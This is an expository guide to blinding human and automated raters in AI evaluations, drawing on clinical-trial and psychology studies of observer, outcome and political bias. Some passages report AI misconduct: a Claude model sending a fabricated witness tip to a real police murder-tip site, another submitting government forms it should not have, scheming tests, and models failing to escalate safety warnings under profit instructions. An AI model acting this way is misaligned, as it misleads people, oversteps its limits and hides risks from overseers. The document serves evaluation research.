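| Fact to hide | Where a rater might find it | How to hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Model's name | File names, folder paths, the model's own introduction | A random code for each transcript, and a placeholder for the name in the text |
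| Developer | Company and product names in the instructions or tools | A search for every such name, with the same placeholder |
| Experimental condition | The order of the files, or instructions that only one group received | One shuffled pile for all conditions, without the instructions that the rubric doesn't use |
| Hypothesis | The briefing, or conversation with the research team | A neutral description of the study, and raters from outside the team |
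| Automated score | A spreadsheet column, or a warning flag in the rating software | A separate file that raters can't open until their labels are final |

*Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) compared two AI systems for psychiatric interviews and describes an unusually thorough blinding procedure. The researchers gave each transcript a random code, removed formatting markers, turn counts and data on response length, and shuffled the order separately for each evaluator. They told the evaluators only that the study compared two conversational systems, without saying which one they expected to do better. Each scenario had a pair of transcripts, one from each system, but the evaluators didn't know this, and none of them scored both transcripts in a pair.

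The researchers also excluded anyone who had published on AI in psychiatry within the previous 24 months, to limit expectation bias. But people who publish on a subject often know it best, so a similar rule might leave an evaluation of specialised virology answers without enough competent raters.

Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, asked two people to score explanations from agents built on four different language models. They hid and randomised the agents' identities so that neither person knew which agent had written which explanation. Neutral names can still create expectations if they are reused. If every transcript from one model is labelled "Agent A", a rater who has seen three bad ones has a reason to expect a fourth. Giving each transcript its own code avoids this.

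File names can reveal the condition to raters and are easy to overlook. *ManimAgent* (2026), a study of AI agents that make educational videos, hid any such file names from raters, along with the prompt, the code, the record of revisions and the automated score.

To prepare 400 web-shop transcripts from two models, someone who will not rate them might give each transcript a code and store a key linking each code to its model where the raters can't access it. A script would then replace the names of models and companies, delete time stamps and standardise the layout. A second person would read 20 of the cleaned transcripts for clues the script missed, such as a folder named after the model. Each rater would then receive the transcripts in a different random order and submit final labels before anyone opens the key.

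Raters from outside the team are easier to blind, since people who ran the tests may recognise the transcripts. Medical researchers have the same difficulty. In *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials*, Kahan, Rehal and Cro (2015) examined 125 trials in which some of the people involved knew who was receiving which treatment and someone had to assess the main outcome. Only 26% reported blinded assessment. The share was 71% when the assessors had no other involvement with the patients, and 24% when the patients' own doctors or carers assessed the outcome.

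### Scores that raters have already seen

An automated score may sway a rater more than a model's name, because the score is already an answer to the question the rater was asked. Psychologists use the term "anchoring" for people's tendency to keep their estimates close to the first number they see.

In *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents*, Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh (2020) asked 77 crowdworkers to rate chatbot replies for readability and coherence, using any number they liked. Some raters also saw a reference reply with a score of 100. When raters scored both qualities on one screen, the average rating was 58.92 without the reference and 72.94 with it. On separate screens, the averages were 61.25 and 69.02.

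The reference also made raters agree more in three of the four comparisons. On one screen, the intraclass correlation rose from 0.74 to 0.92 for readability and from 0.76 to 0.86 for coherence. On separate screens, it rose from 0.15 to 0.73 for coherence but fell slightly for readability, from 0.87 to 0.84. An evaluator who looked only at agreement would usually prefer the ratings made with the reference, although the raters may have agreed more because they all started from the same number.

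The experiment had only 18 to 22 people in each group, and it couldn't separate the effect of the number from that of the reference text, which gave raters information about what a good reply looks like. It also didn't test showing raters a score for the item they are rating, which would probably influence them more because they could copy it.

Showing raters an automated grader's score does the most damage when their labels will be used to check that grader. In *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (2026), language models wrote the next message a user might send in a conversation, and automated graders decided whether it was a genuine follow-up. People labelled the same messages without seeing the model's identity, the grader's label or its reasons. On a set of difficult examples, GPT-5.4 mini agreed with these people 87% of the time as a grader, while the full GPT-5.4 agreed 77% of the time. If the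 raters had seen the larger model's labels first, they might have been swayed by them, and the researchers could have chosen the worse grader.

In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), a study of agents that operate phones, the two experts saw the instruction, the history, the screenshot and the safety rules, but not the model's identity, the automated scores, the existing reference labels or each other's judgments.

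Existing scores can also bias automated grading. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, used language models to grade other models' descriptions of short animations, and compared the grades with published averages for human viewers. An early version of the grading prompt included the human average for each clip, which made the comparison partly circular, so the researchers removed it.

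Raters sometimes need to see the automated score, for example to explain where a grader went wrong. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) describes staged unblinding for this purpose. Raters first check that a question and its reference solution are sound. They then write their own rubric, see the model's answer for the first time and grade it. After they grade it, the software shows them the automated rubric and score and asks whether they prefer those or their own. Their initial grade can serve as a reference label, but their later preference is weaker evidence because they know which rubric is their own.

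### Rating the same patients with and without blinding

The most direct evidence on blinding comes from medicine. In some clinical trials, two sets of assessors judged the same patients, but only one set knew which treatment each patient had received. Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues pooled 21 such trials, with 4,391 patients, in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (2012). Most of the outcomes required judgement, such as whether a wound had healed or how severe a patient's chest pain was.

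They measured each treatment's effect with an odds ratio, which is the odds of failure in the group given the new treatment divided by the odds in the comparison group. The odds of failure are the number of patients for whom treatment failed divided by the number for whom it did not. An odds ratio below 1 favours the new treatment. On average, the unblinded assessors' odds ratio was 0.64 times the blinded assessors', so the unblinded assessors exaggerated the benefit by 36% (95% confidence interval 4% to 57%).

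For outcomes scored on a scale, such as the severity of an illness, a similar comparison published in 2013 estimated the exaggeration at 68%. It covered 16 trials with 2,854 patients, and its confidence interval was very wide, from 14% to 230%. One trial had the largest bias even though it used a scale on which assessors normally agree closely, with an intraclass correlation of 0.87.

An AI evaluator can't correct unblinded ratings by applying either percentage. In the 2012 review, the unblinded assessors were more optimistic in only 15 of the 21 trials. Hróbjartsson and colleagues point out that their average probably mixes neutral assessors with strongly predisposed ones, whose bias would be much larger than 36%. Employees who rate their own company's newest model might be strongly predisposed, but some conscientious raters overcompensate and rate against the result they expect.

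### How 12 changed labels can distort a comparison

This kind of bias is differential error, meaning that mistakes are more common in one of the compared groups than in the other, or lean in a different direction. Even a small amount can change a result.

Suppose an evaluator has 200 transcripts from a new model and 200 from an old one. Blinded raters call 40 of the new model's transcripts unsafe and 60 of the old model's. An unblinded rater who expects the new model to be safer changes six of its borderline labels from unsafe to safe, and six of the old model's from safe to unsafe. The table compares this error with two other kinds, assuming the blinded labels are correct.

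| Ratings | New model unsafe | Old model unsafe | Gap | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinded | 40 (20%) | 60 (30%) | 10 points | 0.58 |
| Unblinded, with six labels per model changed in the expected direction | 34 (17%) | 66 (33%) | 16 points | 0.42 |
| Blinded but careless, with 10% of labels wrong at random | 52 (26%) | 68 (34%) | 8 points | 0.68 |
| Unblinded and lenient to both models, but more so to the new one | 26 (13%) | 49 (24.5%) | 11.5 points | 0.46 |

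The unblinded rater in the second row agrees with the blinded raters on 388 of 400 transcripts (97%), but widens the gap between the models by more than half. The careless raters in the third row make over three times as many mistakes, but their errors are equally likely for both models, so the gap narrows slightly. An evaluator who picked the set of ratings that agrees more with the blinded labels would get the one that distorts the comparison more.

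The biased result also looks more certain. If the two models were equally safe, the probability of a gap of at least 10 points would be about 1 in 50, and the probability of a gap of at least 16 points would be less than 1 in 4,000.

Collecting more transcripts doesn't correct the raters' bias. If both models were unsafe in 25% of transcripts, the same habit of changing 3% of labels would create a false gap of 6 points. With 200 transcripts per model, an evaluator would probably attribute the gap to chance. With 2,000 per model, chance would produce such a gap less than one time in 10,000, so the evaluator would report it as real.

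The last row follows the pattern that Hróbjartsson and colleagues found in medicine. Unblinded assessors missed failures in both groups, recording 35% fewer than blinded assessors among patients given the new treatment and 18% fewer among the others. Applied to the two models, those percentages widen the gap by only 1.5 points but make both models look safer than they are. If a company has promised not to release a model that is unsafe in more than, say, 15% of transcripts, the new model would pass with a measured rate of 13% when its true rate is 20%.

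In the medical trials, too, a few biased labels were enough to shift the results. In the median trial, reclassifying about 3% of patients would have removed the difference between the blinded and unblinded results. In one multiple sclerosis trial, reclassifying two of the 140 patients would have removed it. The blinded and unblinded assessors disagreed about far more patients, 22% in the median trial, but most of these disagreements cancelled out.

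For the same reason, blinding only a small sample is a poor way to check unblinded raters, and Hróbjartsson and colleagues advise against it. A random sample of 50 from the 400 transcripts would contain, on average, one or two of the 12 changed labels, which almost any evaluator would dismiss as ordinary disagreement.

### Why a larger comparison found no effect

Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*, reached a different result. They compared trials that blinded their assessors with trials on the same medical question that did not, rather than comparing two assessments of the same patients. Across 397 trials with subjective outcomes, the ratio of odds ratios was 1.01 (95% credible interval 0.86 to 1.18), where 1 means no difference. The most subjective outcomes showed no sign of exaggeration either.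 Hróbjartsson, who had led the 2012 review, helped conceive this study, and the team wrote that the result surprised them.

The newer study is much larger, and its interval excludes an average exaggeration of 36%. An average exaggeration of between 4% and 14% would fit both studies' intervals, but the results point in different directions. Several differences between the designs could explain this.

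When two assessors judge the same patients, the treatment and the rest of the trial are also the same. Trials with and without blinding can differ in many other ways. For example, trials that imitate everyday medical practice may be less likely to use blinding, and may also find smaller benefits because patients don't always follow the treatment. This could hide the exaggeration by unblinded assessors. Moustgaard and colleagues adjusted for several such differences, one at a time, and the result didn't change much, but they couldn't rule out others.

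The ratio would also be pulled towards 1 if some trials were misclassified as blinded or unblinded, or if assessors in blinded trials found out the treatment. The study could include only medical questions on which reviewers had pooled blinded and unblinded trials, and reviewers may be more willing to pool them when the two kinds give similar results.

The earlier design also has a weakness, because few trials use two sets of assessors and those that do may not be typical. A team might pay for a second set because it suspects the first will be biased.

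The comparison on the same patients seems more relevant to AI evaluations because it isolates the effect evaluators care about, which is whether knowing which model wrote a transcript changes the label a rater gives it. The newer study is still a good reason to doubt that unblinded raters always exaggerate, or that they typically do so by a third. Moustgaard and colleagues recommend keeping blinding as a safeguard until others have repeated their work. The case for blinding is even stronger for transcripts, because a script can hide a model's name in seconds, which is much easier than hiding a surgical scar.

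### Telling users that a model is better or worse than it is

*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily a description can create expectations about an AI model. The researchers recruited 162 people online and gave each of them one of six models from the GPT and Claude families. Before using it, each person saw a page with a model's name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. A third of them saw a description of the model they were about to use, a third saw a better model from the same family, and the rest saw a worse one. Someone using GPT-3.5 might therefore believe that it was GPT-5.

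People who had read the flattering description rated the model's intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average before typing anything, compared with 4.79 for those who had read the unflattering one. The first group also gave higher ratings for usefulness and ease of use, averaging 4.21 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.96 for the second group.

Everyone then worked with their model on three tasks: trying to reproduce a picture, writing to an employer about a job and making up funny phrases to fit sets of initials. Afterwards, people who had expected too much lowered their ratings and people who had expected too little raised theirs, which narrowed the gap but did not close it. The size of the remaining gap is less certain than that of the initial gap, because Morabito and colleagues tested the initial gap and the changes for statistical significance, but not the remaining gap.

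The quality of the finished work depended on the model people had actually used, and the researchers detected no effect of the description. GPT-5 graded the work, and its grades correlated only weakly (0.30) with those of human raters, about as weakly as the human raters' grades correlated with one another. GPT-5's grades still reflected the real differences between models, so they would probably have shown a large effect of the description too.

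The experiment measured the impressions of users, who had no rubric and were summing up a whole session when they said how intelligent a chatbot seemed. Trained raters apply written definitions to a single transcript. They may be less influenced by a model's reputation, but this experiment can't show by how much. Morabito and colleagues go too far when they conclude that the data behind public leaderboards measure expectations at least as much as the models themselves, because each participant used one model under a stated name and nobody compared two anonymous ones. Their advice to anyone who collects users' judgments is easier to defend. They recommend hiding the model's identity, or else measuring what users expected and taking it into account.

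Morabito and colleagues partly followed this advice themselves. The raters who checked GPT-5's grades didn't know the model, the description or the automated score. But they belonged to the researchers' own laboratory and knew the study's general aims, so they weren't fully blind to the hypothesis.

### When hiding everything is impossible

A rater may recognise a model from its style. Some models use many headings and bullet points, while others often apologise or repeat certain phrases, and a rater who uses one of them every day may need only a paragraph to identify it. Morabito and colleagues acknowledge that anonymity fails if people can work out the model from its output. Similarly, in medicine, Hróbjartsson and colleagues left out trials in which the blinding had clearly failed, for instance because a ceramic implant was visible on the X-ray.

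Evaluators can standardise the layout without much harm, unless the rubric covers presentation. Rewriting the text to disguise its style is riskier. In the web-shop transcript, the label may depend on the exact words "good, that should be enough to report", and a paraphrase could make the model sound more or less guilty. It is safer to leave the wording alone and mix in transcripts from several other models, so that raters who find a style familiar can't assume it belongs to one of the two candidates. Raters who seldom use the models are also less likely to recognise them.

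Graders sometimes can't apply a rubric without information that reveals the condition. In a study by Zhang and colleagues, graders judged descriptions of animations in which triangles tricked one another, chased one another or drifted at random. A grader can't decide whether "the big triangle is teasing the small one" is an appropriate description without knowing which kind of clip it was. The researchers therefore told the graders the type of clip and what it was meant to show, but hid which model had written the description.

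Safety evaluators often have to make the same compromise and hide only some of this information from raters. In the scheming tests where agents learned that their operators were about to deploy a harmful second agent, raters have to read what an agent had learned to judge whether it objected. This reveals the condition, but the evaluator can still hide the model, the hypothesis and the automated score. Evaluators should use the rubric to decide which context raters see, including whether they see the later consequences of an action and the model's private reasoning.

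In studies of how people use AI, the participants can't be blinded. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a trial in which novices attempted laboratory tasks with either language models and the internet or the internet alone. The novices knew their group, but the researchers hid it from the people who assessed their work.

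Each participant had a secret code, such as WZQZ, for submitting samples, and a pseudonym, such as Wise Wolf, for everything else. The two couriers who collected the samples knew which group each participant was in, but they took no part in designing the study, assessing the results or analysing the data. Staff mixed the samples from both groups and assessed them in batches, so that nobody could guess a sample's group from when it arrived. The team wrote its analysis plan and code before learning who was in which group.

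Blinding also protected the team's decision to lower the pass mark for one task after the trial had ended, which might otherwise have looked suspicious. The team still didn't know which samples came from which group, so it couldn't have deliberately chosen a mark that favoured one group. An AI evaluator who finds a flaw in a frozen rubric can likewise correct the flaw before opening the key.

Blinding the assessors doesn't remove the effects of the participants' expectations. People who know they have AI help might try harder, or give up sooner when the help disappoints them. That would change the quality of their samples, and a blinded assessor would record the change accurately. The study would then measure the combined effect of having the AI and knowing about it.

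### Checking whether raters can guess the condition

Evaluators can test the blinding by asking raters to guess which model or condition each transcript came from and comparing the guesses with chance. Kahan and colleagues note that medical researchers rarely test or report whether assessors have worked out which treatment patients received. Evaluators should ask only after raters have submitted all their labels, because asking earlier would encourage raters to look for clues and might reveal the hypothesis.

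Suppose a rater guesses which of two models wrote each of 100 transcripts, half from each model. Random guessing will get between 40 and 60 right about 96% of the time, so a score of 61 or more suggests that the rater can sometimes tell the models apart. A rater who recognises 40% of the transcripts and guesses the rest will get about 70 right, and has a 98% chance of reaching 61. With only 20 transcripts, a comparable threshold is 15, and the same rater has only a 42% chance of reaching it. A score below the threshold on a short test is therefore weak evidence that the blinding worked.

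Raters can also beat chance without recognising either model. In the example with 200 transcripts per model, a blinded rater might assume that the old model is less safe, and guess "old" for every transcript labelled unsafe and "new" for the rest. That rater would be right about 60 of the old model's transcripts and 160 of the new one's, or 55% of the 400, so their score should be compared with 55% rather than 50%. Asking raters to explain their guesses also helps. "It always uses bullet points" identifies a clue that the evaluator can remove from the next batch, while "it behaved badly" may be only an inference from the conduct under evaluation.

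Recalculating the result using only the transcripts whose model this rater guessed correctly would be a mistake. These are 60 transcripts from the old model, all labelled unsafe, and 160 from the new model, all labelled safe. The ratings would look heavily biased, even though the rater's expectations had affected only the guesses, not the labels.

If raters recognise the models, the evaluator can measure how much a name affects their labels by adapting the method of Morabito and colleagues. The evaluator randomly assigns raters to see the same transcripts with either the correct names or the names swapped. If both groups change six labels per model in the direction they expect, the first will find a gap of 16 points and the second a gap of 4. The difference shows the bias, and the average, 10 points, matches the blinded result. This works only if the names affect both groups equally, and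 a rater who recognises a model's style may not believe a false name. The evaluator also has to deceive some of the raters and should tell them so afterwards, as Morabito and colleagues did.

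## Rating conduct before learning how it turned out

Raters who don't know which model wrote a transcript may still know what happened next, such as the web shop's double charges, and this can cause outcome bias. Evaluators can hide the outcome, as they hide the model's name, until raters have labelled the conduct.

### The physician whose patient died

Baron and Hershey (1988) reported five studies of this bias in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*. Undergraduates read about medical decisions and monetary gambles that other people had made under uncertainty, and learned how each turned out. They then rated the quality of the thinking, the decision-maker's competence, or their own willingness to let that person decide for them. They gave better ratings when the outcome was good, even though they understood that they had all the relevant information the decision-maker had. Those who were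 asked said that outcomes shouldn't count.

The first of these experiments had only 20 participants. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated it with 692 people and a preregistered plan, and outcomes again affected the ratings.

In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test as part of a survey of 2,058 Americans. Participants read about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but some patients die from the operation. His physician decided to go ahead. Half the scenarios ended in success and half in the patient's death, and participants rated the decision from -3 (a very bad decision) to 3 (an excellent one).

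| | Operation succeeded | Patient died |
|---|---|---|
| Stated risk of dying from the operation | 8% | 2% |
| Average rating | 1.66 | 0.88 |
| Average rating from the same people about four weeks later | 1.64 | 1.04 |

On this scale, 2 means "correct, all things considered", and 1 means the opposite decision would also have been reasonable. The patient's death lowered the average rating by 0.78 points, or about 0.6 standard deviations, but didn't lead the average participant to condemn the physician.

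The two groups rated slightly different decisions, because the physician whose patient died had taken the smaller risk. The man could expect to live another 10 years without the operation, or 15 years if he had it and survived. Allowing for the risk of death, the operation gave him an average of 13.8 years at a risk of 8% and 14.7 years at 2%. Participants who considered only the odds would therefore have given the higher rating to the decision that ended in death. The gap of 0.78 points probably understates how much the outcome would affect ratings if the risks were equal.

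The gap may also overstate the bias, because the scenario didn't tell participants that they knew everything the physician knew. A death is more surprising at a 2% risk than at an 8% risk, and some participants may have suspected that the physician had overlooked a warning sign. The experiment is good evidence that outcomes sway ratings, but evaluators can't use the 0.78-point gap to correct ratings of anything else.

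Toubia and colleagues also had a language model answer as each participant, based on that person's other answers in the survey. These simulated participants all approved of the decision, and their ratings didn't differ significantly between the two endings. This doesn't show that automated graders are immune to outcome bias, because the odds favour one physician and the outcome favours the other. Neither may have affected the model's ratings, or the two effects may have cancelled out. A better test would give an automated grader the same transcript with two different endings and count how many labels change.

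### How hindsight bias differs

Hindsight bias is the tendency, after learning a result, to overestimate how likely it had seemed beforehand. Outcome bias instead distorts judgments of how good the decision was. A participant in the physician experiment could accept that the risk was 2% and still rate the physician lower because the patient died.

AI transcripts seldom include how likely a bad outcome was, so a rater can make both errors in the same rating. A rater who reads about the double charges may decide that they were bound to happen, and then that the agent was reckless to ignore an obvious danger.

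Suppose harm counts as foreseeable under a rubric if a careful observer would have put its probability at 20% or more. Before learning the ending, a rater estimates a 10% chance that the agent's false report will lead to wrong charges, and labels the harm unforeseeable. A rater who learns the ending first might estimate 30% and label it foreseeable, although the agent had the same information in both cases. Evaluators can prevent this by collecting the estimate before they reveal the ending.

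Evaluators can sometimes also measure the probability of a bad outcome. If they simulate the same false report 100 times and it leads to wrong charges in 12 runs, they can give raters that figure. This leaves less room for hindsight bias, but the physician experiment suggests that outcome bias can persist even when people know the odds.

### Users who do well and credit the agent

People who have used an AI agent know their own outcome especially well. In *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words*, Gurney, Pynadath and Wang (2023) reanalysed two studies in which people searched simulated locations with a robot. The robot entered each location first and advised whether to wear protective gear. Participants could follow or ignore the advice, but anyone who entered a dangerous location without the gear died in the simulation.

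The researchers had scripted the robot's sensor readings, so people who worked with the same version received the same sequence of good and bad advice. Any difference in how well they did came from their own choices. Yet people who chose correctly more often rated the robot higher on benevolence, which was measured with statements such as "The robot is concerned about my welfare."

This held in both studies after the researchers controlled for the version of the robot and how often each person followed its advice. In the second study, which had 45 locations, each additional correct choice was associated with a benevolence rating 0.10 points higher on a seven-point scale, so someone who made ten more correct choices would be expected to rate the same robot one point higher.

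The evidence on ability is weaker. In the second study, people who chose better also rated the robot as more able, but adding their choices did not significantly improve the statistical model (p = 0.079). In the first study, too few people completed the ability questions for a useful test. People who chose better rated the robot's integrity higher only in the first study.

These are correlations, since nobody assigned participants to do well or badly. More attentive people may have made better choices and noticed more of the robot's good points. Still, the result is a reason not to rely on users alone to judge whether an agent was honest or well-meaning. Evaluators can also ask people who don't know how the user fared to rate the agent's messages.

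### A false tip about a murder

A real case shows how to separate an agent's conduct from its consequences. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several times when Claude models did things on real websites that they should not have done. In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then perform them. On 18 July 2026 it reached a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders.

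The model submitted the form, writing that it might have information about the case and had seen "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. It had seen nobody, and according to Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the page didn't describe a suspect. The police later found the tip marked as spam in the site's records, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). Nobody had forwarded it to investigators.

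Raters also need to know what the model was told to do. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes Anthropic as saying that Haiku's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. In a separate incident, a Claude model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before submission. A rater who confused the two cases would wrongly conclude that Haiku had disobeyed an instruction not to submit forms.

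A rubric can divide the case into four questions.

| Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | It sent a made-up witness account to a real police site. |
| What could it have known? | It could have known that it had seen nobody and that the form was for tips about a murder. Whether it realised that someone might act on the tip is unresolved without its reasoning. |
| What harm was foreseeable? | The tip could have wasted investigators' time or upset the victim's family. It named nobody, which made a false accusation less likely. |
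| What harm occurred? | The tip did not affect the investigation, because it never reached the investigators. |

Anthropic's statement that the cases it found had "minimal real-world impact" is relevant only to the last question. Southern reports that Claude seemed to be writing example content rather than trying to deceive anyone. That explanation is plausible given the task and is a reason not to label the tip deceptive, but it doesn't make the tip true or submitting it acceptable.

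The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident unacceptable. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the tip and another 9 to notify them. This criticism concerns the company's monitoring, so it should not affect the rating of the model's conduct.

If the tip had reached a detective who then spent a week on it, only the answer to the last question should change. Suppose two models each send 20 equally false tips to police sites, and spam filters catch 90% of the first model's tips and 50% of the second's. Raters who call the conduct serious only when a tip reaches a detective will record 2 serious cases for the first model and 10 for the second, even though the models behaved identically.

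### When an outcome is evidence about the decision

Hiding outcomes discards useful evidence when the rater lacks facts that the agent had, because bad decisions lead to bad results more often than good ones do.

Suppose an agent installs 100 software updates, and raters can't see the test results it saw beforehand. It is careless with 20 and careful with 80. Eight of the careless updates (40%) and four of the careful ones (5%) cause outages. Before learning the outcome, a rater should put the probability that a given update was careless at 20%. After learning that it caused an outage, the rater should raise this to 8 in 12, or 67%.

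But a rater who can read the test results and the agent's commands can see directly whether the agent was careless, so knowing about the outage adds little. Baron and Hershey's participants were in roughly this position, since they understood that they had all the relevant information. When the record is incomplete, recovering the missing part is better than inferring it from the outcome. In the example, a rater who treated every outage as proof of carelessness would be wrong about 4 of the 12.

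Outcomes also count when the rubric asks how much harm an agent did, even if nobody could have foreseen the harm.

Across many decisions, outcomes can reveal poor judgment that is hard to see in any one transcript. If an agent takes 500 actions and estimates a 2% risk of failure for each, about 10 should fail. If 50 fail, the agent is badly underestimating the risks. The evaluator can make this comparison from the logs without showing the outcomes to the people who rate individual transcripts.

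### Revealing the facts in stages

Raters sometimes need information that could also bias them. Forensic scientists handle this with a procedure called linear sequential unmasking, which the psychologist Itiel Dror helped develop. For example, a fingerprint examiner records the features of a smudged print from a crime scene before seeing the suspect's print. Otherwise, the examiner might start to see the suspect's features in the smudge. The examiner can revise the record later but has to document the change.

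Evaluators can use the same procedure for transcripts:

1. The rater reads the agent's instructions, the information available to it and its actions, up to and including the one in question.
2. The rater labels the conduct, estimates how likely harm was and notes how confident they are. The software then locks these answers.
3. The software reveals the next piece of information, such as the agent's private reasoning or, at the last stage, the outcome.
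4. The rater can add a new label and a reason for the change, but can't overwrite the old label.

The transcript has to stop immediately after the action, because an agent's later messages often reveal what happened. For the false tip, raters would see the submitted form but not the spam flag. Anyone who remembers the news coverage already knows the outcome and should rate a different case. Evaluators should also include transcripts that didn't lead to an incident, so raters can't assume every case ended badly.

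Suppose raters label 40 of 200 transcripts "reckless" before learning the outcomes. They then learn that 50 cases ended badly and 150 ended well. They change 12 labels to "reckless" among the cases that ended badly, and 6 from "reckless" to "acceptable" among those that ended well. The number of "reckless" labels rises only from 40 to 46, but raters have changed 18 labels, all in the direction that outcome bias predicts.

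The recorded reasons help distinguish bias from legitimate corrections. "I missed the command that deleted the backup" refers to something the agent did, which the evaluator can check in the transcript. "Customers lost a lot of money" refers only to the result. The frozen analysis plan can specify that the locked label counts unless the rater identifies a fact they overlooked in the original record. Evaluators should also check the cases that ended well for similar oversights, since raters have less reason to reread those.

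The experiments on outcome bias support hiding the outcome at first, but they didn't test this staged procedure. Locking a label might make raters reluctant to change it even when they should. Evaluators could check for this effect by giving a second group of raters all the information at once and comparing the two groups' final labels.

### Scoring answers again without the reasoning

A model's private reasoning can sway a rater too. A decision not to report a safety concern may look worse if the model has just written about protecting profits. Evaluators can test whether this affects their results by hiding the reasoning and scoring the same answers again.

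*The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) used this check in a study of how business instructions affect AI models. Eight models played a financial assistant at a fictional manufacturer of cleaning products. Each received a document containing an ambiguous warning and a reassuring comment from one of the company's experts. In one document, safety incidents had risen from one to two to four over three quarters, but the expert noted that they were still below the threshold for informing the board. Some prompts also gave the model the primary objective of maximising profitability.

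The models accepted the expert's reassurance without flagging or escalating the concern 6.8 percentage points more often when given that instruction. All 3,600 answers were scored again with the models' reasoning hidden, because a grader who reads about profitability can guess the condition and may disapprove of the motive, which could affect the score. The effect was then 6.7 points.

The two sets of labels agreed on 94% of answers and differed on about 216. Each condition had 1,200 answers, so a change of 0.1 points corresponds to about one answer. The other differences either cancelled out or didn't affect the comparison.

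This is not evidence about human raters. Three automated graders did the original scoring by majority vote, and So does not specify who or what did the second round. Two people checked a sample of only 100 answers. Even with the reasoning hidden, there may have been clues to the condition, because the answers included short explanations in which a model could mention profits. The second round makes it unlikely that the separate reasoning produced the effect, but it can't rule out that those explanations contributed.

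Whether raters need to see a model's reasoning depends on the rubric. A grader can tell what a model recommended from its answer alone. In the web-shop case, raters need the reasoning only for the question about deception, so an evaluator can have them label the report's accuracy first and lock that label before revealing the reasoning.

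## Keeping raters' politics out of the labels

Evaluators can hide a model's name or an outcome from raters, but they can't remove the raters' own politics. To help keep those politics out of the labels, they can hide cues that trigger political reactions, choose raters with differing political views, and write questions that leave less room for opinion. Which of these steps they need depends on what they want to measure.

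### A fixed definition or people's perceptions

Evaluators can ask raters whether an answer is politically biased for two reasons. One is to check the answer against a fixed definition, such as giving arguments for only one side of a dispute. Left-leaning and right-leaning raters who apply that definition correctly will choose the same label, so a consistent gap between them suggests ideological bias or a vague rubric. The other is to learn how the public perceives the answer. If most Republicans find it slanted and most Democrats don't, that gap is part of what the evaluator wants to measure, and training raters to agree would remove it.

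Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, describes an answer about the death penalty from a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba. The answer supported abolition because execution leaves no second chance, and it mentioned neither victims' families nor deterrence. Any competent rater could confirm that it gave only one side, but whether it seemed left-leaning was a question for the public. The Americans who rated it thought it leaned left.

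*Whose truth is it anyway?* (van der Velden, Loecherbach and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction for research on political texts. Researchers comparing the positions of news outlets need a single definition and thoroughly trained raters, while those studying how articles affect readers need to know how different readers understand them.

| | Fixed definition | Perception |
|---|---|---|
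| Example | Does the answer give arguments for only one side? | Does the answer seem slanted, and towards whom? |
| Suitable raters | People who have passed a test on the rubric | A sample of the people whose views the evaluator wants to know |
| Meaning of a gap between left and right | Probably an error to investigate | Part of the result |
| What to report | One label per item, with any unresolved cases | A separate figure for each group |

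The trouble starts when evaluators ask raters for their impressions and then report the majority's answer as a fact about the model.

### How much politics can change a label

Raters' politics can strongly affect their impressions. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans how offensive and how racist they found 15 posts. More conservative raters tended to see less racism in posts that were prejudiced against Black people. The correlation was -0.44, so political leaning could account for about a fifth of the variation between raters. Conservative raters were also more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic, so an evaluator couldn't correct their ratings by adding a fixed amount to every score.

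In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts. Raters' beliefs about racism again predicted how they rated the prejudiced posts, but their political leaning was not a significant predictor. These results are strong evidence that perceptions differ. But Sap and colleagues deliberately asked for opinions and gave raters no definition of toxicity, so the results can't show how much of the difference would remain under a detailed rubric.

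The pattern extends beyond toxicity. *When Conservatives See Red but Liberals Feel Blue* (Webb Williams, Casas and colleagues, 2025) examined labels for American images and Dutch texts and found that raters' political identity and gender were associated with significantly different labels on a range of tasks.

Politics can even affect what people report seeing. The Cultural Cognition Project's *They saw a statutory ambiguity* describes an experiment in which 200 Americans watched the same video of a protest. Half believed the protesters were outside a clinic, opposing abortion. The other half believed they were outside a recruitment centre, opposing the US military's ban on openly gay members. Viewers had to decide whether the protesters had obstructed and threatened people. Those with opposing outlooks disagreed even when they believed they were watching the same protest. Viewers who shared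 an outlook also disagreed if they believed the protests were different.

Raters of the web-shop transcript might likewise disagree about whether the agent noticed the failed tests, depending on which party's merchandise the shop sold.

### Party names on ambiguous statements

A party's name can also sway raters who have no strong feelings about the party, because they think they know what it stands for. In *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts*, Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer (2017) gave ten raters each 200 statements about immigration from election manifestos. They attached party names at random and left some statements without one.

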